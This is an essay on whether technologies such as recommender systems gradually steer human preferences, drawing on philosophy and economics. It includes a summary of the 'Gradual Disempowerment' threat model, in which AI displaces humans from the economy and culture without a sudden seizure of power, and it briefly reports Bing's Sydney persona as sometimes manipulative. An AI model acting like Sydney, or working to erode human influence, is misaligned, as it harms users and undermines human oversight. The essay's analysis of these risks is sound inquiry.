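# The Dog on the Leash: Whether Technology Steers Human Preferences, and Whether Gradual Drift Can Be Detected

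## What the leash metaphor says, and the terms needed to test it

The dog on the leash is a metaphor for the possibility that tools lead the people who think they are directing them. A dog on a loose leash trots ahead of its owner and often turns the corner first. It may think the walk was its own idea, but the owner picked the route. In the metaphor, people are the dog and technology is the owner. The hypothesis is that television, markets, search engines and video feeds gradually change what people want in a direction they never chose, while people still regard the new wants as their own.

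Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists each study part of this hypothesis, mostly without using the leash metaphor. It matters in practice because shops, elections and product tests all use what people want as the measure of success. If a product also changes what its users want, their satisfaction is weaker evidence that it serves them. For example, a restaurant that has spent years getting its regulars used to salt learns little by asking them whether the soup is salty enough.

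Suppose Ana joins a video service to learn woodworking so she can build a bookcase, and she searches for lessons on joints and finishes. The service uses a recommender system, which is software that chooses what to show a user by predicting responses such as clicks or time spent. Three years later, Ana watches two hours of short clips a day, few of them about woodworking. Nobody forced her to watch them, and she says she prefers them.

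### Four claims in one picture

Anyone who says Ana is on a leash makes four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

1. Something leads. Without the service, Ana's preferences would have gone elsewhere.
2. It leads in a direction that the follower did not set. Ana never asked to become a person who likes short clips.
3. The follower takes the walk for its own choice. Ana thinks the new preference came from her.
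4. The leader was once the one led. The service began as Ana's tool and fetched what she searched for.

In this sense, the leash leads the dog only if the dog would have taken a different path without it. Likewise, to claim that something leads a person's preferences is to compare them with a baseline, the course they would have taken without that influence. Many people tire of woodworking, and Ana might have done so even if she had never subscribed. Nobody can observe what her preferences would have been without the subscription, so the claim is harder to test than it looks.

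Influence alone doesn't show who sets the direction, because people sometimes arrange for others to change them. A woman who hires a running coach in the hope of coming to enjoy running lets the coach influence her preferences, but she chose the direction herself. The claim that the dog believes it chose the walk is separate. It concerns a belief about causes, which can be mistaken even if the walk only benefits the dog.

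The claim of reversal is about history. In *Program or Be Programmed*, the media theorist Rushkoff says that people usually build a technology to serve values they already hold, then start to accommodate it as it becomes part of their world. They learn to cross the street carefully because of cars, clear forests to make way for cables, and give the television the room they once kept for conversation. These examples show changes in behaviour and surroundings, but they don't show whether people also came to want something different. The fuller argument, that people can lose control of their tools by small steps, also requires an answer to that question.

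"The follower" could mean one person or a whole population. The average preference in a country can shift although no single person changes, because the old die and the young grew up with something else. For the leash to be interesting, the dog has to be a person, or many persons considered one at a time. *Are We Losing Control?*, an essay on AI, raises a similar problem by asking who "we" are and what "control" means, and it describes the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything as absurd. It also asks whether control is like steering a car on a network of roads, or like steering while the map itself changes. The changing map fits Ana fairly well, because she makes every turn herself on roads that the service can rearrange overnight.

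### Who is the dog, and who holds the leash?

Writers have used the image for more than two thousand years, and they disagree about nearly every part of it.

The oldest version of the leash metaphor comes from the Stoics, a philosophical school of the centuries after Alexander the Great. They held that fate, a chain of causes that carries out a providential god's plan, brings about everything that happens. Zeno, who founded the school, and Chrysippus, its third head, compared a human being to a dog tied by a rope to a moving cart, which drags the dog if it doesn't follow willingly. The dog stands for any person and the cart for fate. A wise person knows that fate is leading him and doesn't mistake the route for his own choice. In the prayer by the Stoic Cleanthes that Futility Closet's *Insight* (2026) reprints, the speaker asks Zeus and Destiny to lead him and says that he follows readily,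 since he would have to follow in any case.

Chrysippus held that fate works through what people decide, according to O'Keefe (2016) in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*. O'Keefe therefore thinks the obvious reading of the cart, in which the dog's decision makes no difference to where it ends up, is wrong at least for Chrysippus. Suppose you are fated to survive a snakebite. You survive because you go to the hospital for the antivenom. The trip is as much a part of fate as the recovery, and it can still be true that you would have died at home. Chrysippus also compared a person to a stone cylinder on a slope. A shove starts the cylinder, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, an outside impression may trigger an action, while the person's character accounts for how he acts.

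The difference matters for technology because Ana taps the clips herself; nothing drags her. If the service leads her, it does so through her own decisions, as fate does on O'Keefe's reading, so the fact that she chose each clip settles very little about whether she was led. Cicero saw this difficulty. He liked the distinction between the shove and the shape, but he doubted that an action is really up to someone who could not have made things turn out otherwise. As O'Keefe explains the worry, fate also produced the character that responds to the shove. If we replace fate with three years of recommendations, the worry is that Ana picks the clip according to her own taste, but the recommendations may have formed that taste.

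The most famous modern version is about genes and culture rather than individuals. In *On Human Nature* (1978), the biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that "genes hold culture on a leash", which makes culture the dog. He added that the leash is very long, but that values will stay within limits that depend on their effects on the human gene pool. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, who quotes the passage in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, objects that microscopic genes cannot hold leashes, and wants the analogy analysed rigorously before anyone decides whether it is science or poetry. More substantively, he argues that genes cannot specify every possible connection between neurons, because the connections vastly outnumber the genes. Natural selection should therefore favour teachability, meaning a brain that can learn whatever its culture has to teach.

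Wilson's leash also differs from the Stoics' rope. The leash limits how far the dog can go but lets it move freely within that radius, whereas the rope ties the dog to a cart that tows it. The leash hypothesis about technology is that it tows people as the cart does. In Ana's case, this means that the video service pulls her towards the clips, and doesn't only restrict what she can watch, which it obviously does.

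Peter Richerson, who with Robert Boyd was among the main developers of the theory of cultural evolution, has often replied to Wilson that there is a pretty big dog on the other end of the leash. The reply appears in ProSocial World's *A Socio-Cultural Anthropologist Makes Dual Inheritance Theory Come to Life*, a review of a book by the anthropologist Robert Paul. The point is that a leash carries force in both directions, so a heavy enough dog can pull its owner along. The reviewer then reverses the roles, so that culture restrains genes. His example is the surprising number of past societies that sustained themselves by importing children instead of bearing them. He compares this reversal to robots that might someday control the people who invented them, which is the most literal version of the claim that the one now leading was once led.

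Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, reviewed the evidence on both sides of this dispute. Their best example of genes holding culture back is early stone tools, which stayed the same for nearly two million years, apparently because the toolmakers lacked the inherited capacity to make more complex ones. The tools then grew more complex at an accelerating rate. They conclude that, over the long run, culture is "probably driving human evolution", partly because a genetic generation takes two or three decades, while a person can learn something and pass it on within seconds. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, had investigated the same hypothesis, that culture took a leading role in the evolution of genes. This research shows that a claim of reversal can be precise enough to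 argue about with data, although it is not evidence about video feeds.

The psychologist Blackmore (1996) went further than most in a lecture on memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's name for units of culture that people copy from one another. She took up his idea that brains evolved for genetic reasons, but that once brains existed, memes could spread by copying and need not stay subservient to genes. In later work she used "memetic drive" for a process in which memes force genes away from a baseline, the direction they would otherwise have taken.

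Her lecture also contains a rule that anyone writing about leashes could adopt. She let herself say "memes want x" only where she could translate it as the claim that memes that have the effect of producing x are more likely to survive than memes that do not. The rule answers Rolston's complaint about genes with hands, and it also works for software. A video service can take up Ana's evenings without anything in it wanting to, as long as items that keep her watching appear on her screen more often than items that don't.

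*#DogThinksItChooses*, an anonymous web manifesto from April 2026, casts people as the dog, four billion years of evolution as the holder of the leash, and AI as the destination of the walk. It describes a leash "loose enough to feel like freedom", on a dog that strains towards a tree in the belief that the tree was its own idea. No other version states the follower's mistake so plainly. But the argument is badly flawed because it treats every attempt to slow AI down as friction that evolution will eventually get around, so no event could count as evidence against it.

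In the AI researcher John Schulman's use of the metaphor, the AI is on the leash. His talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* proposes that a capable AI system should ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "okay". Schulman admits that "leash" is a slight misnomer, since the model would enforce the limit on itself. He also says that the system might have to teach the person the relevant background, perhaps even with a quiz. This would put the person in the odd position of relying on the system for the knowledge she needs to control it, which Schulman doesn't dwell on.

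The closest thing to a direct statement about technology and values is Jones (2026), *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a Gresham College lecture that asks whether AI might domesticate people. Wolves lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps, and over generations they became animals that live in comfort and no longer provide for themselves. People who rely on AI for groceries, health warnings and company could become dependent in the same way, and Jones warns that they may adapt their habits, their attention "and even values to fit machine logics". In his account, people change because they are comfortable, rather than because something pulls them along as a leash would. He contrasts this with "human re-wilding", meaning technology that does less for people and leaves them able to choose, even inefficiently. The lecture offers warnings and illustrations but does not measure anyone's values. One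 of the experts quoted by Pew Research Center addresses preferences a little more directly, saying that algorithms that feed people's desires back to them make them into people they did not consciously intend to be.

The full version of the leash metaphor, with technology at one end and a person's preferences at the other, has no obvious originator. Its parts come from people who were arguing about other things.

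### Preferences, tastes and beliefs

A *choice* is something a person does, such as when Ana taps a clip. A *preference* is a disposition to rank one option above another, which she has even while she sleeps. Her choices can differ from her preferences. If one clip follows another automatically and she never gets round to stopping them, she may spend an evening on something she would rank below a lesson on dovetail joints. If she says she prefers the clips, her statement is a *report*, which may match her choice and still be wrong about her preference.

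A person's preference depends on her beliefs and her tastes. A *belief* is something she thinks is true about the options, such as that a lesson will make her better with a chisel. A *taste* is the part of the preference that doesn't depend on her beliefs, such as how much she values being good with a chisel or an hour of laughing at nothing much.

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has a standard way to keep these apart. Ana faces a menu of options, M. For each option x she holds beliefs about how likely it is to bring each outcome o, written p(o | x). Her tastes attach a value u(o) to each outcome. Her ranking of the options then follows the sum

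V(x) = Σ p(o | x) · u(o)

taken over the possible outcomes, and if nothing gets in the way she picks the option in M with the highest V. Real people are messier than this. Still, the formula gives each word its own place. M is what is on offer, p is belief, u is taste, and V gives the preference.

A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. Ana might like the clips but wish she didn't. She might also be happy to like them but object that a company influenced her taste. The claim that she did not set the direction depends on her meta-preferences, because a change she wanted is hard to describe as a direction someone else chose.

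An *endogenous preference* is shaped by the institutions, goods or technologies that a person uses it to evaluate. The salted soup is a simple example. Such preferences are very common, and most are harmless, as when people learn to like olives by eating them. An *adaptive preference* has adjusted to what is available or familiar. If Ana moves to a flat with no room for a workbench and finds after a few months that she no longer cares for woodworking, her preference has adapted, whether or not her video service also influenced it.

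*Preference drift* is a slow change in preferences, made of steps too small to attract attention and not necessarily in any consistent direction. *Steering* is drift that something other than the person pushes in a consistent direction, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose Ana's tastes move one tiny step a day for a thousand days, either towards the clips or away from them. If each direction is equally likely, she will usually end within a few dozen steps of where she began. If on average 55 steps in a hundred go towards the clips, she will end about a hundred steps closer to them. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from a single day's step.

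If steering is one kind of drift, a person who was steered also drifted, while something kept pushing her. Popular writing often treats drift and steering as opposites. *Algorithmic Behavioral Colonization* (2026), a web essay on software products, includes the line "You didn't drift. You were optimized." Neither term implies wrongdoing. A good teacher steers her pupils' tastes for years, and few would call her a manipulator. *Manipulation* is an accusation, since it means influence that is illegitimate because of how it works, though people disagree about what makes it illegitimate.

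### Three explanations of Ana's change

Something about Ana changed in three years. It could have been her options, her beliefs or her tastes.

Suppose Ana's options changed. The long lessons are still on the service, but the first screen shows clips, and finding a lesson takes ten minutes that she doesn't have after work. Only M has changed, so if someone put the lessons back in front of her, she would watch them. Her remark that she prefers clips means only that she prefers them to whatever else is on the screen.

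Alternatively, her beliefs may have changed. Suppose she values skill with a chisel at 10 and an evening's relaxation at 6. At first she thinks an evening lesson has an 80 per cent chance of giving her some skill, which makes it worth 8. She thinks the clips relax her nine times in ten, which makes them worth 5.4, so she watches the lesson. After a year of crooked joints, she puts the chance of learning anything at 40 per cent. The lesson is now worth 4, so she switches to the clips, even though she cares about woodworking as much as before. Her new belief may be accurate, or it may be a mistake that a good teacher could quickly correct.

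Or her tastes may have changed. She still gives the lesson an 80 per cent chance of teaching her something, but she now values the skill at 5. The lesson is again worth 4, so she switches. Forty minutes on dovetails now bores her. Neither a better menu nor better information would bring her back to the lesson.

The last two stories end with the same number and the same behaviour, which is why researchers have trouble telling tastes from beliefs in data. Each story also calls for a different response. If her options have changed, the remedy is better options, and if she holds a false belief, it is better information. If her tastes have changed, it is not clear that anything needs a remedy.

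Under each of the three explanations, either Ana or the service could have been leading. The service may have made the lessons hard to find, or Ana may have taken a job that leaves her no time to look for them. Her doubts about the lessons may come from the crooked joints she has cut, or from a stream of clips in which experts make everything look effortless. Her tastes may have changed because two hours a day of quick rewards made slow ones dull, or because she is three years older. To find out what changed, someone could put the old lessons back on the first screen, tell her truthfully what they would do for her, and see what she watches. If she still chooses the clips, her tastes have probably changed. Whether the service changed them depends on what would have happened if she had never subscribed, and she might have given up woodworking in the second year anyway.

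## The argument that people are led by small steps

Suppose that on the day Ana subscribed, someone had shown her what her evenings would look like in three years and asked whether she wanted them. She had joined to build a bookcase, so she would probably have refused. But nobody asked her that. She decided about one clip and then another, and each decision seemed fine when she made it. The argument that technology leads people by small steps generalises from cases like hers:

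1. Tools change what is easy, available and normal.
2. These changes alter what people want.
3. Each step is acceptable by the standards that people hold when they take it.
4. The standards move as people take the steps.
5. So people can reach a state that they would have rejected at the start, without ever meeting a step they object to.

The conclusion is only that this can happen, not that it usually does or that the final state is bad. But if the premises are true, people's agreement to each step is weak evidence that they would have agreed to the overall change.

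How far someone can go in this way depends on how quickly her standards move. In an invented example, Ana starts out objecting to more than 30 minutes of clips a day. Her viewing grows by one minute at a time, and with each added minute the most she will accept rises by 45 seconds. She doesn't object to a step until she is watching 117 minutes a day. If her limit had never moved, she would have stopped at 30 minutes, and if it had risen by a full minute each time, she would never have stopped. In general, if the limit starts at c and rises by a fraction k of every small step, she can get to about c / (1 − k) before she objects. With k at three quarters, that is four times her original limit. With k at one tenth, it is 33 minutes, only 3 minutes above her original limit, so moving standards matter only if they move fairly fast.

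### Where the premises come from

The political theorist Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, imagines two neighbours on the same street, one walking and one driving, to illustrate how tools change what is easy and normal. The driver wants to invite his friend to dinner, so he slows down, honks and shouts. The honk startles the friend, who can't make out the words. Then another driver honks from behind, and the first has to move on. Cars also changed what was normal for people on foot. Police in San Diego repeatedly arrested a young man who liked long walks at night, and his case reached the US Supreme Court, which ruled in his favour.

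Winner calls the way people accept such changes technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. People think of a tool as something they pick up, use and put down again, so they judge a new device on narrow grounds, such as whether it works better than the old one or makes a profit. Later they describe everything else it changed as a side effect. He compares this to signing a series of contracts and learning the terms afterwards. He rejects technological determinism, the view that technology causes social change and people can only watch, because it ignores the real choices people have along the way.

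Television is his example of how far this can go. He writes that people in the 1930s would have laughed at a forecast that Americans would one day watch seven hours a day, his figure for his own time. But they might have found the forecast unbelievable and still liked the idea. To support the argument's conclusion, someone would have to show that they would have turned down that much television.

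Whether such changes also alter what people want is an empirical question with its own body of evidence. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee proposes coevolution as a mechanism, in which technology and people each keep changing the conditions in which the other develops. For example, Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook. After forty years of writing software, Lee thinks that programming languages, code libraries and search engines affect what engineers build more than their deliberate decisions do. He calls the opposite belief, that people design technology from the top down, "digital creationism". Lee offers illustrations rather than measurements, so his argument is a reason to look for changes in what people want but not yet evidence of them.

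The law professor Frischmann (2016), in *Thoughts on Techno-Social Engineering of Humans and the Freedom to Be Off*, mentions scholars with a rival explanation. They insist that nothing shapes people's preferences, and that people only discover over time what they wanted all along. On that view, Ana always had a taste for short clips and needed a video service to find out. Her tastes stayed the same while her beliefs about the clips became more accurate. Three years ago she would still have refused to spend her evenings as she does now, but because she didn't yet know that she liked such clips.

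Frischmann thinks that technology does shape preferences, and that people miss this because they weigh the costs and benefits of each step without looking at where the steps lead. In his example, his first-grade son came home delighted that his school had picked him to wear an activity watch. The school district, which had a $1.5 million grant to improve physical education, asked the selected children to wear the watches for nine days, including in bed and in the shower. This step is easy to accept on its own, because childhood obesity is a real problem, the grant covered the cost and every family would get a report. The other parents he asked saw no problem and let their children take part. Frischmann did not, because he worried that the programme would also teach a generation of children to accept a device that monitors them around the clock and reports to other people.

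Frischmann then imagines the school board proposing, a few years later, to add a sensor for brain activity so that teachers can see who is paying attention. By then everyone is used to the watches. Each upgrade seems justified on its own terms, and in his words, "the first step makes the second more palatable, harder to resist or even notice". Here he clearly states the premise that standards move.

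The brain sensor is fiction, however, and Frischmann admits that his stories don't prove anything. Inattention is a simpler explanation for the part that really happened. People had accepted the watches because nobody had compared them with the standards they already held. When Frischmann wrote to the district and called the programme "child surveillance", people who had never thought about it in those terms suddenly found it creepy. A good description is enough to correct inattention, but if their standards had changed, his letter wouldn't have bothered them.

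### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Quinn (1990) devised a case in which someone ends up in a terrible situation even though his standards never change. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, so close together that he can't feel any difference between one and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting, and he gets $10,000 each time. He may never turn it down, except that at the start of each week he can try out other settings before the dial goes back to where it was.

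Each week the offer looks excellent, since he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. If he always accepts, he will have ten million dollars after about nineteen years. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and eventually he will be in so much pain that he would gladly give up the whole fortune to go back to 0.

The self-torturer is trapped because his preferences aren't transitive. In an example from Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he may prefer setting 51 to setting 4 because of the money, and 103 to 51 for the same reason, without preferring 103 to 4. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. One more bite of food won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will. He saw the same pattern in smoking and in pleasant moments of idleness that add up to a wasted life.

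Some people deny that each turn of the dial is a good deal. If there is no pain at 0 and agony at 1,000, the pain must get worse somewhere in between, even if he can't feel it getting worse from one week to the next. Each payment also matters less to him as the money adds up. The first $10,000 might pay off half of his student debt, while the last brings him from $9,990,000 to ten million. So there must be some setting at which one more turn does him more harm than the payment does him good, though he can't find it by comparing neighbouring settings. If this reply is right, some steps are mistakes even though each one seems acceptable to him when he takes it.

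Quinn advised the man to choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. This is sensible, but it conflicts with a standard theory of rational choice, under which people should not turn down an option they prefer. Even if he has decided to stop at 300, he will prefer 301 when he gets there.

The puzzle supports the premise that each step can look acceptable when a person takes it, and it shows that a series of such steps can lead to an outcome he rejects. It does not support the premise that standards change. The man dislikes pain and likes money as much in the last week as in the first, which is why he would pay to go back.

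Ana wouldn't pay to go back, because she likes the clips. The self-torturer can tell from his pain that something went wrong, but if Ana's tastes have changed, she has no such signal. He can also compare 0 with 700 at the start of any week, whereas she can't spend a trial evening as the person she will be in three years. She has the advantage that she can cancel her subscription at any time, but this isn't much use to her when she doesn't want to go back.

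Quinn's advice also suits the man better than it suits Ana. He can plan to stop at 300 because his dislike of pain won't change before he gets there. Ana could decide on her first day to stop at half an hour, but by the time she reaches that limit she may think it was silly.

### Are created wants worth less?

Economists had a version of this dispute long before recommender systems existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that people would not feel many of the wants that remain in a rich society if left to themselves. He used the term "dependence effect" for the way the process that satisfies these wants also creates them. He concluded that such wants can't be very urgent, and that society needed more public services rather than more private goods.

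Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope didn't originate with him, and he found it absurd to conclude that this made it worth less. Schools even set out to give children a taste for literature, and they employ producers of literature to do it.

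Hayek is right on this point, and anyone who calls Ana's new preference worthless just because a service produced it is making Galbraith's mistake. But the argument from small steps assumes only that tools change what people want, and Hayek accepted that.

Hayek's second objection is more serious. Galbraith wrote that wants are the "fruits" of production, which suggests, without quite claiming, that producers determine what people want. Hayek replied that no producer can do that, because its rivals are also trying to win customers over and every customer still chooses among their offers. The example of other customers also influences people far more than any single producer does. The resulting environment shapes people's tastes, but nobody planned it.

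But Hayek conceded that if a producer really could determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. When he wrote, people found out what they liked by watching their neighbours and looking at goods that many competing sellers displayed. A recommender system arranges the whole display for one person, such as Ana, and changes it according to what she does. This is closer to the case Hayek conceded, but still some way from it, because Ana has neighbours and could switch to another service.

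Competition also cancels out only some of this influence. If two firms advertise different soaps, neither may gain much ground on the other, but both have told people to buy soap. Similarly, ten video services competing for Ana's evening all draw her away from the workshop, even though each promotes a different service.

### The argument applies to literacy too

Writing is an example of being led by small steps. The Sumerians first used it for facts and figures, and it later developed into a full script that could record everything people said. Someone recording sheep on a clay tablet hadn't agreed to live in a world of novels, contracts and tax forms. Some people in a society without writing might well have refused that world if anyone had described it to them. So if being led by small steps were enough to make an outcome bad, literacy would be bad.

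The argument explains how people can arrive somewhere, but it isn't enough to show that they should regret arriving. That depends on whether anyone can trust their changed standards. Frischmann accepts a similar point about books. A novelist uses a tool to produce feelings in readers, which is engineering in Frischmann's sense, and people generally celebrate it. He thinks a digital environment would differ mainly in its scale and in how it surrounds people while adapting to each of them, but he admits that these differences are hard to mark and evaluate.

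But if, as this reply implies, the same process led people both to reading and to watching short clips, showing that the process took place gives no reason to complain about the clips. At most it removes one defence of them, that nobody ever objected.

### Users push back

Users often refuse technologies or change them, so technology can't have very tight control over them. Frischmann kept his son out of the watch programme. Lee suggests that teenagers may have had more influence on Facebook than its software engineers, and that a very different social network might have emerged if people had been happy to pay for one. In *Utopia?* (2016), which describes a future in which connected devices run most of daily life, Frischmann and Selinger write that a change of direction, even by 180 degrees, is always possible.

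Whether this defeats the argument depends on when people push back. If they do so early, they are objecting to a step by the standards they started with, so the argument doesn't describe their case. If they push back later, earlier steps may already have changed their standards. Someone who demands better short clips is reshaping the service, but she isn't asking for her woodworking lessons back. Lee's teenagers and Facebook had a great deal of influence over each other.

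Refusing a technology also becomes harder as it spreads. Winner quotes the remark that you can always turn off your television, and calls it true only in a trivial sense, since television would still fill everyone else's conversation. In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) ask readers to imagine an evil monarch who hates technology and bans the products of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Most people would be horrified, which shows how much they depend on these companies now. But it doesn't show that they were led astray, because they would react the same way to a ban on plumbing, and few people think of their reliance on plumbing as a mistake.

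### A direction without a leader

Steering doesn't require anyone to intend it, because selection can supply the direction. This answers a sceptic who might ask who is doing the leading, given that the people who build software, like Hayek's producers, have no common plan.

Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, but a badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. The sea thus determines which designs get copied, and no builder has to understand why a hull works. An audience's attention could shape video clips in the same way.

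Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any sudden seizure of power. All three serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human workers, customers and citizens. If AI takes over those roles, the three no longer depend on people, and voting and buying influence them less. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms that insist on human decisions would lose to firms that don't, and the winners could spend their wealth on influencing politics and culture.

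The chapter on culture is the most relevant to preferences. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, even harmful variants have needed people to carry them, so one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that create, choose and pass on culture would weaken this limit, because a variant could spread by being easy for machines to reproduce.

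Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. With a few lines of prompting, models from other companies would take on the same character. Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little harm. The example shows a cultural pattern spreading with machine help and without anyone planning it, but it doesn't show that the pattern changed what any human wanted.

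Kulveit and colleagues also note that culture is harder to analyse than the economy, because it shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. The modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. The premise about moving standards applies here on the largest scale, since people judge changes in their culture by values that the culture gave them. They argue that we can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare, even if it largely determines their preferences.

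*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and others like it for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. This criticism is a serious problem for a prediction that humanity will end up permanently powerless, but it matters less for the argument from small steps, which needs only enough steps to take people past what they would once have accepted. Ana, for example, would still be watching the clips if video recommendation had stopped improving in her third year.

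### Would values have drifted as far anyway?

In an online discussion about whether humanity is losing control of its future, two participants doubted that human values would drift arbitrarily far if technology stopped developing. One of them thought that technological development, especially farming and modern industry, had changed the world much more than random drift in values had. He argued that changes in values, such as becoming less egalitarian or more tolerant of slavery, resulted to a significant degree from earlier technological and economic changes, and were not why people took up farming.

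A third participant offered a counterexample. For centuries, vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are more similar to India's. Technology doesn't obviously explain the difference, which matters a great deal to the animals. The second participant called it a good example and agreed that such variation can last for a very long time, but he still thought technology dominates over longer periods. He guessed that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC by less than half as much as it actually did.

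He again explained this by selection. The technology available at a given time favours some kinds of society over others, and over thousands of years the favoured kinds become common. He added that if selection became much weaker in future, random drift might matter more.

If he is right, technology accounts for much of the change in whole societies' values, which would otherwise have stayed fairly stable. But his estimate is, as he said himself, an intuition, and nobody can test how values would have changed over the last twelve thousand years without the plough. It also concerns whole societies, whose values can shift from one generation to the next even if no single person changes. In that case, each generation would start with the standards the last one ended with, and nobody would live long enough to reach a state they would have rejected at the start.

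## Evidence that markets, media and tools change what people want

Nobody can rerun twelve thousand years of history without the plough to see whether people would want different things, but people's wants also seem to change within a few years. Economists disagree about whether they really do, and data alone won't settle it. If Ana switches from lessons to clips, one economist can say her wants changed and another can say they didn't, and both explanations fit what she did.

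### Could tastes stay fixed while behaviour changes?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes don't change capriciously or differ much between people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they want economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and they think economists who say that people simply started to like something else are giving up.

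The claim is less strange than it sounds, because they don't mean tastes for particular goods. In their theory, people want things like the enjoyment of music, and they produce these for themselves out of goods, time and skill:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skill)

Each Z is one of the things people ultimately want, and U, which ranks combinations of them, never changes, but people's skills do. Someone who has listened to a lot of good music gets more out of an hour of it, so she needs less time for the same enjoyment. Stigler and Becker call what she gives up for that enjoyment a shadow price because it isn't a market price. As it falls, she chooses more musical enjoyment, just as she would buy more apples if they became cheaper.

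Ana's case could work the same way. Suppose that when she joined the service, she needed ten minutes of clips to get one good laugh and wanted three laughs an evening, so she watched for half an hour. After three years she knows the performers and the running jokes, and a laugh takes only four minutes. Because each laugh takes less time, she now wants thirty an evening and watches for two hours. If she had wanted only six, she would have watched for 24 minutes, less than at the start. So her growing skill leads to more viewing only if the number of laughs she wants grows by a larger factor than the time per laugh shrinks.

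On this account, Ana really did change in what she can get out of a clip, rather than discovering a liking she had always had. In the formula for ranking options, the probability that a clip makes her laugh went up, while the value she places on laughing stayed the same.

The theory also covers habits that become less satisfying. Stigler and Becker think that using heroin lowers a person's later ability to get euphoria from it, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If the user cuts back only slightly on euphoria as a result, he takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria. Perhaps Ana watches clips to relax. At first, ten minutes gave her one unit of relaxation, and she watched for half an hour to get three. Now one unit takes an hour, so she settles for two. She again watches for two hours, but she gets less relaxation than she did at first.

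Both explanations fit her viewing time, but Stigler and Becker suggest that her response to a price could distinguish them. A per-minute charge would make Ana cut her viewing sharply if she had become good at enjoying clips, but only slightly if the clips had become worse at relaxing her.

They add that someone who takes up heroin with an accurate idea of what it will do to him is better off than if somebody had stopped him. That claim depends heavily on his idea being accurate. If Ana takes small steps without looking ahead, her tastes could stay fixed and she could still end up in a situation she would have refused, because she didn't foresee what three years of clips would do to her ability to relax.

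Habits get a similar treatment. Making a decision takes time and information, so it often pays to repeat the last one. Take a shopper who buys the same item again and again. A search for the best price costs her C and finds a price p, and what she pays then creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase until she searches again. She does best to search once every r purchases, where approximately

r = √(2C / δp)

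If a search costs half as much as the item and the price rises by 1 per cent with each purchase, a shopper spends least by searching only on every tenth purchase. On the other nine, she will appear to be buying out of habit.

The same reasoning explains why habits outlast temporary changes. It isn't worth learning new ways for a situation that will soon end. This complicates the test of putting the old lessons back on Ana's first screen. If the lessons came back for only a week and she carried on with the clips, she might just be following a sensible habit.

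In this theory, even advertising doesn't change tastes. An advertisement makes people think, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of what they already want. If an advertisement persuades someone to buy a watch for prestige, it has changed her belief about the watch, but she wanted prestige all along. Stigler and Becker are arguing directly against Galbraith, who thought that advertising creates wants.

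Most of the leash hypothesis is compatible with their view, because they hold only Ana's ultimate aims fixed. On their account, her preference between a clip and a lesson has still changed. They also admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they ask economists to judge it by how many useful explanations it yields, which makes it more a research strategy than a finding. Nobody can directly observe skill at enjoying clips, and if economists can assume that it grows or shrinks as needed, they can use it to explain nearly any change in what someone watches.

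### Institutions as teachers

The economist Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed the evidence that markets and other economic institutions influence people's values and tastes as well as distributing goods. He thinks people choose few of their preferences deliberately and pick up most of them the way they pick up an accent, through exposure, by copying others, or as a side effect of something done for another reason, such as moving abroad for work.

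He describes several ways this can happen. People may see the same set of options differently when a market offers it than when a family or a government does. Market rewards may affect people's wish to feel competent and in charge of their own lives. Markets also influence who deals with whom and for how long, and therefore whether a reputation for honesty is worth having. The tasks people do at work shape their values and the way their minds work. All of this affects how children and newcomers learn what to want.

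Institutions can also change behaviour without changing preferences. A shop assistant may smile at customers all day because her employer pays her to. To show that the job changed her preferences, someone would have to find her smiling at strangers on her day off. Bowles proposes that an institution has changed a preference only if the new preference helps to explain what people do outside that institution. By this test, if people see an option differently only while they are in a market, the market hasn't changed their preferences.

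The experiment he cites in most detail is by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke (1965). They had people work on different sets of tasks for less than four hours and never mentioned family or way of life. Afterwards the participants' attitudes had changed, including both their beliefs about how best to organise a work group and their abstract values about the individual and society. The experiment passes the test in one respect, because the changes extended well beyond the tasks. However, attitudes that changed so quickly might soon change back, and some were beliefs, not tastes.

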